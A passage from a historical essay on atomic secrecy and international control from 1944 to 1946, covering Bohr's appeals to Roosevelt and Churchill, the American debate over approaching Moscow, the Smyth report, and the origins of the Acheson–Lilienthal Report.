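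Since July 1946 the two governments had split new supplies of uranium ore equally, and Britain was accumulating far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 a new arrangement gave the United States most of the ore and provided for the two sides to exchange information in nine agreed areas. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. Arneson acknowledged that the Americans shared less under the arrangement than Britain wanted, chiefly because of the 1946 Act.

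### How the exchange resumed

The Soviet test of 1949 gave both governments a reason to cooperate more closely, but Fuchs's arrest the next February ended talks on a fuller partnership. Congress made a first exception in October 1951, when *Public Law 235* allowed the government to share information on reactors and the production of fissile material with countries that kept secrets well enough. The law still barred sharing information on weapon design. A further amendment in 1954 led to a limited agreement with Britain in 1955.

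By late 1957 Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had shaken American confidence. Congress amended the law again, and on 3 July 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange weapon designs and let Britain buy a submarine reactor. A 1959 amendment added transfers of nuclear materials and non-nuclear weapon parts. An ally could receive help with weapon design only if it had already made "substantial progress" towards nuclear weapons.

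The cut-off did not stop Britain from building a bomb, but it probably delayed it, because British engineers had to design plants that the Americans already knew how to build. The length of the delay is hard to estimate, since Britain was also short of money and materials. The government had announced its plutonium reactors before the Act passed, so the cut-off did not create the British programme, although Lee writes that some in Britain welcomed the exclusion for forcing the country to become independent.

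Congress ended the cut-off on terms that were worse for preventing the spread of weapons. Britain got full cooperation after proving it could build a hydrogen bomb, so other allies could see that the way to get American help was to build a weapon first. France did not qualify in 1958 and tested its own bomb in 1960.

The better argument for the cut-off is that it limited what Soviet spies could learn. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and headed theoretical physics at its main nuclear laboratory until his arrest. Donald Maclean, another Soviet agent, was a British secretary to the Combined Policy Committee in Washington. If the Americans had kept sharing weapon designs with Britain, Fuchs would very likely have seen their post-war improvements and passed them on. Congress did not know about either man in 1946. The cut-off came too late to protect what Fuchs had already given away, but it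 kept him from learning much more.

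## Niels Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union before the bomb was used

Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project at a time when Klaus Fuchs was already passing bomb research to Moscow. Bohr had supported the attempted publication pact of 1939 and then spent more than three years in Copenhagen under German occupation. He turned down an invitation to Britain in early 1943 because he thought nobody could build a bomb during the war (Aaserud 2006, *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*). That autumn he had to flee, first to Sweden and then to Britain, where he learned how far the Americans had got. He began talking to John Anderson, the British minister in charge, about what the bomb would mean after the war.

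### The memorandum of July 1944

Bohr spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos as a member of the British mission. He made his case in an eight-page memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July, and later published the political part of it in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He did not name the Soviet Union there, though he clearly had it in mind when he warned that the allies might fall out over "conflicting attitudes towards social and economic problems".

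Bohr based his proposal on the belief that the monopoly on the bomb would be short. The project was immense, but it had taken less effort than expected, and the scientists kept finding easier ways to make fissile material and increase its effects, so other countries could follow. Unless governments agreed in time on how to control the new materials, he wrote, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" to everyone's security.

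Bohr did not think an ordinary treaty would be enough, because countries could prepare for an arms race in secret. To prevent that, they would have to open their industries and even their military preparations to one another. He admitted that such concessions "would hardly be conceivable" unless every country gained security in return. But he thought the bomb might give countries a reason to make them. Since no country could protect itself alone, the urgent need for mutual confidence should make it easier for states to form a new kind of relationship. This step in his argument is the most hopeful but also the weakest, because governments can badly need an agreement and still not trust one another enough to make one.

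Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union while it was still their ally and the bomb was unfinished. In July 1944 he wrote that an early initiative should "uproot any cause of distrust" and that waiting might forfeit the chance. In a second memorandum, dated 24 March 1945, he warned that an approach made when preparations for an arms race were already far advanced might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great power would accept. An offer made after the bomb had destroyed a city would be even harder to distinguish from a threat.

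The talks would also show what the Soviet Union wanted, since Bohr argued that governments could judge one another's sincerity only by asking what each would concede. His plan therefore did not require Roosevelt to trust Stalin from the start, because Roosevelt would have learned something from a refusal too. In lectures that The New York Review of Books published in December 1964, Robert Oppenheimer recalled Bohr joking that the approach was "another experimental arrangement", a phrase from quantum physics.

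Bohr proposed to disclose very little at first. According to Oppenheimer, he wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin, or to someone with Stalin's authority, about the future and the need for an open world. In March 1945 Bohr suggested that the first talks need only raise the question of what each government would do if the possibilities opened up by physics, already known in outline, became real. He expected the exchange of information and a share in the industrial benefits to come later, as part of the agreement that the talks might produce. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, overstates this opening offer by writing that Bohr urged the leaders to consider sharing the technology with all nations.

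In the July memorandum, Bohr proposed no verification scheme or sequence of stages. He acknowledged that control would involve "intricate technical and administrative problems" but did not elaborate. In March 1945 he sketched a system in which every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would keep the rules up to date, and an international organisation would decide when countries could safely use nuclear power. He expected supervision to work well because the effort needed to produce fissile material is so distinctive. He still did not say who would open up first, when the Americans would release what they knew, or what would happen to a country that cheated.

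### The meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr wanted to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill in person. In Washington he got back in touch with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and close adviser to Roosevelt, who had heard of the bomb project without official clearance. Frankfurter spoke to the president early in 1944. He reported that Roosevelt was impressed and encouraged Bohr to tell Churchill that the president wanted to discuss the matter with him.

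In London, Bohr found a letter from Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist he knew well, inviting him to work in the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British secret service thought it might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project. They wrote a friendly refusal together.

Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had helped arrange the meeting but feared that Bohr would fail because of his "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression" and "inarticulate whisper". Churchill spent much of the time arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr had little chance to speak. Churchill also rejected Bohr's premise. According to the account published by History News Network, he said that the new bomb was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs" and did not alter the principles of war.

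Six days later Bohr tried again in writing. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he passed on Roosevelt's message that the project held grave dangers and unique opportunities. He also pointed out that the project had taken less effort than expected, which mattered for any future competition. But he did not mention the Soviet Union or propose sharing any information, and he described friendship between Britain and the United States as the main hope for the future. The letter did not make clear what Bohr wanted Churchill to do. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

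The meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August went much better. The president expressed strong appreciation of Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. Bohr wrote to him again on 7 September, the date given in *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA* (1944). Oppenheimer describes a note, written after the meeting, in which Bohr suggested that scientists who had known and trusted one another before the war could help prepare the ground. Oppenheimer thought it might have had "unhappy consequences". The suggestion was risky for Bohr to make because he had just been invited to Moscow.

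### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the bomb at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, on 18 or 19 September 1944, and initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of what they had agreed. Its text, in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), first rejects the suggestion that "the world should be informed" of the project with a view to international control. The two leaders wanted to keep the project strictly secret and thought they might use the bomb against Japan. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

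Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr should be locked up, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Aaserud attributes the suspicion mainly to Bohr's correspondence with Kapitza and partly to his conversations with Frankfurter. The leaders kept the agreement so secret that after Roosevelt's death the responsible American officials had no authenticated text. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a copy, according to the State Department's notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

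Oppenheimer thought Roosevelt and Churchill had completely misunderstood Bohr, who had asked for a private approach to Stalin, not an announcement to the world. Roosevelt questioned Vannevar Bush and Cherwell about Bohr on 22 September, and Bush's understanding was even more garbled. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), he thought Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, using the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by Britain and the United States through their joint control of it. Bohr actually wanted to avoid any appearance of a threat and to bring the Soviet Union in.

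Bush's record also raises doubts about how far Bohr had ever persuaded Roosevelt. Roosevelt told Bush that he had listened to Bohr "for a short time", while Bohr remembered a long conversation. Roosevelt had apparently also claimed to know nothing when Frankfurter raised the subject, and he now wanted to know how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Churchill may have changed Roosevelt's mind at Hyde Park, or Roosevelt may only have been agreeable to a famous visitor.

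Bush and Cherwell vouched for Bohr. Bush wrote in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves had agreed the next day that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet. Bohr's conduct supports their judgment. When Albert Einstein learned that Bohr's efforts had failed, he suggested that the two of them inform leading scientists in other countries directly, but Bohr refused because it would break wartime security rules. The suspicion of Bohr soon passed, but he never regained access to Roosevelt or managed to see Stimson.

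A clearer advocate than Bohr might have avoided suspicion, but Churchill would probably have given him the same answer. In July 1945, when the question was plainly whether to tell Stalin, Churchill still opposed telling him anything substantial. Roosevelt was perhaps more open to persuasion. In September 1944, the same week as the Hyde Park meeting, Bush and James Conant made their own case to Stimson against lasting secrecy.

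### Whether disclosure would have bought trust

Telling Stalin that the bomb project existed would have given away almost nothing because, as Cook describes in *Radioactive Leak*, the Soviet secret police had been receiving reports of British and American atomic research since 1941. Churchill overestimated how much secrecy was protecting. When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, Churchill was sure that Stalin had no idea of its significance, according to a recollection quoted by Hillsdale College.

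Soviet spying also weakens Bohr's case. Stalin would have learned little from the disclosure, and he already knew his allies had been hiding the project from him. He might well have concluded that they wanted credit for telling him what they could no longer hide. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, had suspected that his own agents' reports of 1941 were a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end. He would probably have been at least as wary of information that a rival volunteered.

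Bohr's defenders can reply that Stalin would have learned from an official approach that Washington was willing to negotiate about control, which spies could not have told him. That is a good reason to think the offer would have mattered even though the secret was out. But Stalin would still have had to believe the offer, and that would have depended on what the Americans were prepared to give up, which Bohr left open. The concessions were also unequal, since the United States would have given up a lead that Bohr expected to be short, while the Soviet Union would have had to open a closed society to foreigners. Oppenheimer says Bohr knew this would be very hard for the Soviet government and hoped that early consultation, scientific cooperation and a share in industrial uses would change its policy.

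Bohr's fear that secrecy would breed distrust was reasonable. The historian David Holloway writes in *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin and the Soviet leadership saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. But they might have seen it the same way even after a warning, because the Americans would still have had a weapon they lacked.

### The Soviet visit to Copenhagen

Bohr returned to Denmark after the bombing of Hiroshima, and at the end of October 1945 Beria sent agents to question him. Beria (1945), in *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, wrote that Bohr was "a staunch supporter of the international exchange of scientific achievements" and that this "gave us grounds" for the visit. The agents pretended to be looking for equipment the Germans had taken from Soviet laboratories. One of them, the physicist Yakov Terletsky, met Bohr on 14 and 16 November and asked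 him 22 questions that Soviet bomb scientists had prepared.

Terletsky had studied nuclear technology for less than a week. According to *What Bohr told Beria* (Wellerstein, 2012), Beria preferred him to a more experienced physicist so that Bohr would not learn from the questions how much the Soviet Union knew.

Bohr told Terletsky very little. According to the record in the Wilson Center's *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), Terletsky asked how many neutrons various atoms release when they split. Bohr answered "more than 2" and said that he could not give exact numbers and that they did not matter. Wellerstein points out that they matter a good deal for calculating critical mass and that Bohr undoubtedly knew them. Wellerstein concludes that Bohr revealed essentially nothing beyond what the American government had already published in the Smyth report.

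Bohr also dismissed the idea of a far more powerful bomb made from some new substance. Wellerstein cannot tell whether Bohr was uninformed or deliberately misleading. Deliberate deception is more likely if Oppenheimer was right that Bohr had discreetly referred to thermonuclear weapons in his wartime letters to Roosevelt and Churchill. Bohr wanted governments to agree on openness, but he kept their secrets until they did.

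Bohr spoke at much greater length when Terletsky asked about defence against the bomb. He said that international control was the only defence and that no nation could keep atomic energy to itself, because others could soon discover it independently. Beria did not mention this argument in his covering memo to Stalin. In *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* (1945), Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific leader, assessed only the technical answers. He noted that Bohr had given definite answers about the general direction of the work and picked out one remark, about the use of uranium, for further study.

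Officials in Moscow, then, took Bohr's belief in openness as a sign that he might give away secrets. Beria saw a chance to collect intelligence and showed no interest in Bohr's case for control, which supports the sceptics. But this is weak evidence of how Stalin would have answered an official offer in 1944. Intelligence services question useful people whatever their governments' diplomats are doing, and by November 1945 the Americans had already used the bomb without consulting Moscow about its control.

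### From private diplomacy to the open letter

Bohr continued to approach statesmen privately after the war. In May 1948 he wrote a memorandum for George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, proposing that the United States offer immediate, mutual openness. Each country would give the others access to any information they wanted about conditions and developments within its borders. Bohr thought the offer would help even if Moscow refused it, because a government that refused would in effect admit that it doubted its cause could bear public scrutiny. He hoped Marshall would make the offer at the United Nations that year, but Marshall did not.

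In 1944 Bohr expected talks about the bomb to lead to an agreement that included openness. After two years of fruitless negotiations at the United Nations, he thought instead that countries had to take a decisive step towards openness before they could trust one another enough to agree on control.

Bohr made his case publicly on 9 June 1950 in an open letter to the United Nations. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August, the United States had decided to develop a hydrogen bomb, and the Korean War was about to begin. Bohr published long extracts from his wartime memoranda and called for an "open world", in which every country would have "common knowledge about social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations" in the others. He argued that citizens can work together only if they know the general conditions in their country, and that the same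 is true of nations. He conceded that opening up would demand more of countries that had built new societies in "temporary seclusion", and he urged others to help them adjust.

The letter asked for much more than a private conversation with Stalin, at a time when neither side had much reason to be generous. In the same year, Bohr refused to support the Stockholm appeal for the abolition of nuclear weapons because he insisted that any approach start with a full exchange of information. He also chose not to sign the manifesto on nuclear war that Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued in 1955. Aaserud writes that Bohr later returned to confidential approaches, without much success.

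### How Oppenheimer and the historians judged it

Oppenheimer admired Bohr but doubted that the plan would have worked. Nothing he knew about Stalin gave him "any shred of hope", though he thought nobody could be certain. He believed the main benefit might have been to the United States, because if Americans had followed Bohr's advice wisely and discreetly, they might at least have lost their sense of omnipotence and their delusions about the effectiveness of secrecy. He called that sense of omnipotence "rather blasphemous" in the published version and "rather sleazy" in the Los Alamos lecture transcript that Meade edited (*J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2023).

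The historian Martin Sherwin (1986) called Bohr a "spurned prophet of arms control" in the title of an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Bohr foresaw the arms race and recognized early that each country would need to be confident that no rival was secretly stockpiling bombs. But nobody tried his approach, so the arms race is not evidence that the approach would have prevented it.

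Aaserud, who directed the Niels Bohr Archive, pays more attention to how Bohr worked. In *Niels Bohr's Political Crusade during World War II* (2003), he describes the wartime effort as a "veritable crusade". In his view, Bohr differed from other scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons because he preferred confidential talks with statesmen and put the exchange of information before abolition. Confidential talks suited a secret project, but they left Bohr dependent on two leaders and on intermediaries who could misreport him.

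Wellerstein notes that Bush and Conant had independently reached Bohr's view that ending secrecy could prevent a secret arms race. The physicist Freeman Dyson was therefore too generous when he credited Bohr with originating the whole idea of international control, in an interview quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Niels Bohr and nuclear weapons*. Oppenheimer thought Bohr stood out for insisting on acting early. Bohr wanted statesmen to approach Moscow before the bomb had changed the terms on which the two sides would meet.

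## The American debate over approaching Moscow, 1944–1945

In September 1944, the month Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's advice at Hyde Park, Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned Henry Stimson that secrecy about the bomb could not last. Bush had just heard Roosevelt discuss post-war atomic policy in front of Churchill's scientific adviser. In a note published by Atomic Archive, he complained to Conant that the president was settling such matters with the British without consulting his normal advisers on foreign affairs. Bush suspected that Roosevelt wanted Britain and the United States to keep the peace by keeping the bomb to themselves. He told Stimson that this might drive the Soviet Union to make an extraordinary effort to build its own.

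### The Bush–Conant memorandum

Bush and Conant sent Stimson their alternative on 30 September 1944. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they thought the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. They proposed that all countries freely exchange scientific information under an international organisation, whose staff could enter any nuclear laboratory, industrial plant or military facility in the world. They also wanted the United States to publish the history of the project after demonstrating the first bomb, leaving out the manufacturing and military details. The United States would have shared basic science but kept its know-how, and gained the right to inspect in return.

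The two men also raised the possibility of enormously powerful hydrogen bombs, which would make a secret arms race far more dangerous (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

In October Bush suggested trying out the idea on biological weapons, which officials could discuss more openly. He proposed regular international conferences on epidemics and a central body to collect public health information. If biologists everywhere were in constant contact, he thought, there would be a fair chance of noticing a large secret weapons programme. He told Conant that he saw this as an "entering wedge", a first step towards controlling the bomb. Wellerstein (2012) objects in *Biological Warfare* that "an invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism", since a state can run a hidden programme and its scientists can lie to their colleagues. The objection is weaker against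 the September memorandum, in which Bush and Conant had also asked for access to factories and military sites, though they had not explained why Stalin would grant it.

Neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, who died the following April.

### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

In early May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientists, to advise Truman on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. One member, James Byrnes, was about to become Secretary of State. On 31 May the committee met with General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and a panel of four scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer.

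Oppenheimer suggested a free exchange of information on peaceful uses. He thought the Americans could raise the subject with the Soviet Union in general terms, without describing how they produced fissile material. Marshall was sympathetic and, according to the Nuclear Museum, suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test in New Mexico. They would have learned that the bomb worked and roughly how powerful it was, but little about how to make one. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the same information to everyone three weeks after the test.

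Byrnes feared that Stalin would ask to become a partner, as Britain was, if the Americans told him anything. Bush replied that even the British did not have blueprints of the American plants. But the meeting came to agree with Byrnes that the United States should push ahead with research and production while trying to improve relations with Moscow. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, later described the choice as between early collaboration and trying "to outdistance them in the race". In his recollection, printed in a newspaper held by Papers Past, Byrnes decided against collaboration.

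Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June. Under the plan he described, every country would publish its work on atomic energy, and an international committee would have complete power to inspect. The United States would disclose no secrets until this control was in place. Stimson thought that if the Soviet Union refused, the United States could accumulate enough fissile material to protect itself. He and Truman also discussed what else to ask of the Soviets in return for partnership, including settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Stimson had recently called the bomb a potential "master card" in diplomacy.

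Several scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Leo Szilard, opposed a surprise attack on Japan partly because it could make a later agreement on international control harder to reach. In the Franck Report of June 1945, they argued that other countries would find it hard to trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon, suddenly used it, and then proposed to ban it. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The alternative was to keep its existence secret for as long as possible and use the time to build up an American lead. For an eventual agreement, they suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking every lump of uranium.

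A demonstration would have disclosed about as much as Marshall's invitation, but to many more governments. The Interim Committee's scientific panel doubted that a demonstration would make Japan surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), the panel still advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China that the weapon might soon be ready and inviting suggestions for cooperation. On 21 June the committee accepted part of this advice. It recommended that Truman tell the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan, and suggested that he might propose later talks on making it "an aid to peace".

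### What Truman told Stalin at Potsdam

Stimson still favoured telling Stalin something when the Combined Policy Committee, set up under the Quebec Agreement, met on 4 July. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record his concern that using the bomb soon after a summit where nobody had mentioned it could damage relations among the allies. He had advised Truman to judge the mood at the coming Potsdam summit. If Stalin was frank on other matters, Truman could tell him about the project and suggest discussing its future, but decline to give details if pressed.

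The test succeeded on 16 July, just before the conference opened, and made Truman more confident in dealing with the Soviets. After seeing Soviet officials at first hand, Stimson began to doubt that any control body could work with a state run by secret police. On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusually destructive force. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan.

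Truman did not call the weapon atomic or suggest any talks, so he disclosed less than the Interim Committee had recommended. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. According to Marshal Georgy Zhukov's memoirs, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed afterwards to tell Igor Kurchatov to speed up the Soviet project. The exchange was a poor test of Bohr's proposal, because Bohr had wanted to use disclosure to open negotiations.

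### The Smyth Report

Less than three weeks later, on 12 August, the US government released the Smyth report, making public far more than Truman had told Stalin. Groves had commissioned it from Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist.

Groves was an unlikely supporter of publication. In an interview, Groves (1963) recalled that almost from the start he had wanted to protect the project's secrets from the Soviet Union and every other country. He backed the report because he thought it would help him do so. After Hiroshima, reporters would question thousands of scientists and engineers, many of whom would soon leave the project. An official account showed them what they could discuss, and Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) shows that committee members also worried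 the United States could lose its lead if too little was published, since American researchers needed the science too. British officials questioned the wisdom of the release but eventually agreed to it.

Smyth described the main methods the Americans had used to enrich uranium and explained that they had made plutonium in large graphite reactors. Even without the engineering details, a foreign government could learn which methods had worked and avoid spending years on one that would fail.

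Soviet officials had typeset a translation of Smyth's book by mid-November and printed about 30,000 copies early in 1946. Soviet spies had supplied much more detail on some subjects, but very few people were allowed to see their reports. The Soviet government could give the book to any engineer who needed an overview of the work, and project leaders could check their intelligence against it.

In the first printing of his report, Smyth mentioned that an unexpected "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Some fission products absorb neutrons so strongly that they can shut down the chain reaction. The Army cut the sentence about poisoning from the edition that Princeton University Press published that September. The Russian translators mostly followed the Princeton text but kept the missing sentence, so they had evidently compared the two versions. By deleting it, the Army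 had drawn their attention to a problem that Soviet engineers would have to solve.

Groves got the boundary he wanted at home, but the Soviet Union received a reliable outline of the American programme without giving anything in return. It is hard to say how much time this saved the Soviets, because they also had their spies' reports and were short of uranium regardless.

### Stimson's memorandum and the cabinet meeting

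By 11 September Stimson had changed his mind again. In a covering letter that day, he reminded Truman that at Potsdam he had questioned whether it was safe to share the bomb with a police state. He still hoped the Soviet Union would become freer, but he now thought that demanding internal reforms in exchange for sharing the bomb would make reform less likely, because the Soviet leaders would so resent the demand.

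*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) recommended that the United States approach Moscow directly after discussing the matter with Britain. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if the other two countries agreed to do the same. It might also lock away its existing bombs, provided that none of the three would use one in war unless all agreed. They could exchange the benefits of nuclear power as it developed. France, China and the United Nations would join later, because Stimson thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a large group of small nations.

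Stimson conceded that approaching Moscow meant gambling on Soviet good faith and might bring the first Soviet bomb a little sooner. He thought it riskier to keep negotiating about other matters with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because the Soviets would then build their own bomb in a spirit of distrust and might never accept controls. He wrote that the chief lesson of his long life was that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him".

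Truman's cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Robert Patterson, his successor, supported it, as did Dean Acheson, standing in for Byrnes, and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce. Acheson argued that if the United States kept working with Britain and Canada while excluding the Soviet Union, Moscow would see the three as an alliance against it. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, led the opposition. He said that the bomb belonged to the American people, compared buying Soviet goodwill to appeasing Hitler, and preferred that the United States hold the weapon in trust for the United Nations. The heads of the Treasury, Justice and Agriculture departments also opposed sharing. Newspapers soon reported, wrongly, that Wallace wanted to give the Soviets the secret of the bomb.

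Truman's reasoning may have been simpler. A newspaper report from that month, Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, attributed to him the view that the United States could rightly keep the bomb from Stalin because Stalin had kept superior Soviet rocket guns, tanks and field guns from his allies during the war.

Much of this opposition was to something Stimson had not proposed. Truman asked those present for written views, and Patterson pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson's plan did not include revealing how to produce atomic weapons.

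A more serious gap in Stimson's memorandum was that it did not mention inspection. Without it, the United States could not have known whether the Soviet Union had stopped working on a bomb. On 23 October Patterson told Byrnes that the plan was based on goodwill, the exchange of information and a "right of visitation", but Patterson had added the right of visitation himself. Byrnes answered that cooperation would require free inspection at all times. He said that American representatives could hardly move around Romania and Bulgaria, and that conditions would be much worse in the Soviet Union. According to the State Department minutes of the meeting, Byrnes had put this point to Oppenheimer, who finally admitted that the situation was "pretty bad".

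Byrnes had never liked the idea of approaching Moscow. At an earlier meeting, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he said he had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman raise international consultation with Congress, and that his views were closest to those of Groves. Byrnes believed the monopoly would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but he had little evidence for this. At a conference of foreign ministers in London that September, Molotov had joked about the bomb and conceded nothing important, and the conference had ended without agreement.

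Others feared that if the Soviets advanced during an American freeze, they would have no reason to negotiate. A digest by the Soviet news agency TASS, published by the Wilson Center, quotes the American chemist Irving Langmuir giving this warning. The digest also shows that officials in Moscow could follow the American debate in the press, including Truman's public refusal to share production methods.

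### From Bush's stages to the Moscow conference

Truman told Congress on 3 October that he would discuss the bomb first with Britain and Canada and then with other countries. Stimson had proposed the reverse order, with an offer to Moscow before any wider scheme. Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, the British and Canadian prime ministers, were due in Washington in November, but Byrnes had no detailed plan for the talks until Bush wrote him one on 5 November.

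Bush kept the exchange of science from his 1944 proposal but divided the plan into three steps, so that neither side had to trust the other very much at the start:

1. The United States and Britain would invite the Soviet Union to help set up a United Nations body for exchanging basic science in every field, including fission. This would cost the Americans little, because they expected to publish most of their basic science anyway, and it would show whether the Soviets were willing to open their laboratories.
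2. The United Nations would gradually build up a system for inspecting nuclear laboratories and plants. As the system proved itself, countries would share practical knowledge about nuclear power.
3. Once inspection worked, every country would commit its fissile material to peaceful uses and let inspectors confirm it.

An inspection system might take years to set up, and the Americans would be making fissile material in the meantime. Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested storing new material as metal bars instead of assembling it into bombs, and inviting international inspectors to check the bars once the system existed. They saw this as partial proof of American goodwill, because the United States could not then use the material in a sudden attack. It would lose only the time needed to turn the bars into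 bombs. But the pledge would also have been easy to reverse, and it would not have covered bombs already built.

The three leaders adopted the staged approach in their declaration of 15 November. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same. They would share detailed information on industrial uses only after enforceable safeguards against its use in weapons had been devised. They called for a United Nations commission to draw up proposals and to work in stages, with the success of each stage creating the confidence needed for the next. They had not consulted Moscow, so the Soviet government first saw the policy in a finished Anglo-American text, an approach Stimson had warned against.

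Byrnes took the proposal for a commission to a conference with Molotov and the British foreign secretary in Moscow that December. Before he left, leading senators learned that he might discuss exchanging scientists and basic scientific information before any safeguards were in place. They protested to Truman, who made clear that Byrnes was not to disclose anything at the conference. The senators were objecting to the least risky part of Bush's plan, which he had put first to test Soviet intentions.

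The Soviets accepted the commission but insisted that it answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. Stalin agreed to it in late December, and as Zaidi and Dafoe recount, the UN General Assembly authorised it in January 1946. The Americans reached this first agreement with Moscow fifteen months after the Bush–Conant memorandum, and it settled only where the talks would take place.

### The forecasts and the Soviet test

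Everyone in the debate had to guess how long the American monopoly would last. The last column gives the dates each forecast implies, counted from when it was made.

| Forecast by | Made in | Time before a Soviet bomb | Advice | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3–4 years | Exchange science under international inspection | 1947–1948 |
| Groves | May 1945 | 20 years | Keep the monopoly | 1965 |
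| Interim Committee | June 1945 | 3–10 years | Stay ahead while seeking agreements | 1948–1955 |
| Stimson | September 1945 | 4–20 years | Approach Moscow directly | 1949–1965 |
| Patterson | October 1945 | 5–15 years | Follow Stimson's plan | 1950–1960 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Bush and Conant's estimate was the closest, though a year or two early, while Groves's was about sixteen years too late. Patterson's range, which he said all the scientists agreed on, began slightly too late. American intelligence did little better with four more years of information. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

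Spying explains only part of Groves's error, since Holloway estimates that even without it the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in well under twenty years. The Allies also failed to gain control of the world's uranium. Soviet teams found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and the Soviet Union then mined ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

Stimson and Patterson both argued that the atomic monopoly would end within twenty years at most, so the United States should use the time to get an agreement that would outlast it. This argument did not require an accurate forecast of when the monopoly would end. Groves and Byrnes wanted to gain from the monopoly before it ran out, so they needed it to last a long time. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that keeping the lead would greatly improve the chances of peace, but he did not say what the United States should do once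 the lead was gone.

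## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report: an international owner for dangerous nuclear work

The United States had no plan to present when the United Nations set up its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. That month James Byrnes appointed a committee, chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, to work out what safeguards the country would need. The other members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Groves expected the American monopoly to last far longer than Bush and Conant did, so they had reason to disagree about how much to offer.

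The committee decided at its first meeting that it could only judge safeguards as part of a plan, so it recruited a board of five consultants to write one. The chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. Chester Barnard was president of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Harry Winne was an engineer and vice-president at General Electric, and Charles Thomas was a chemist and vice-president at Monsanto. Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) calls him the report's primary author.

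The board first met on 23 January, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and from 25 February met almost continuously. Its members began with very different views and expected only to list several options with their strengths and weaknesses, but within a month they agreed on a single plan. They revised it twice after long discussions with Acheson's committee, and all five committee members, including Groves, signed the letter recommending it. The State Department published the plan on 28 March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The board called it "a place to begin", and Byrnes released it as a basis for discussion, without adopting it as policy.

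### Why inspectors could not police a ban

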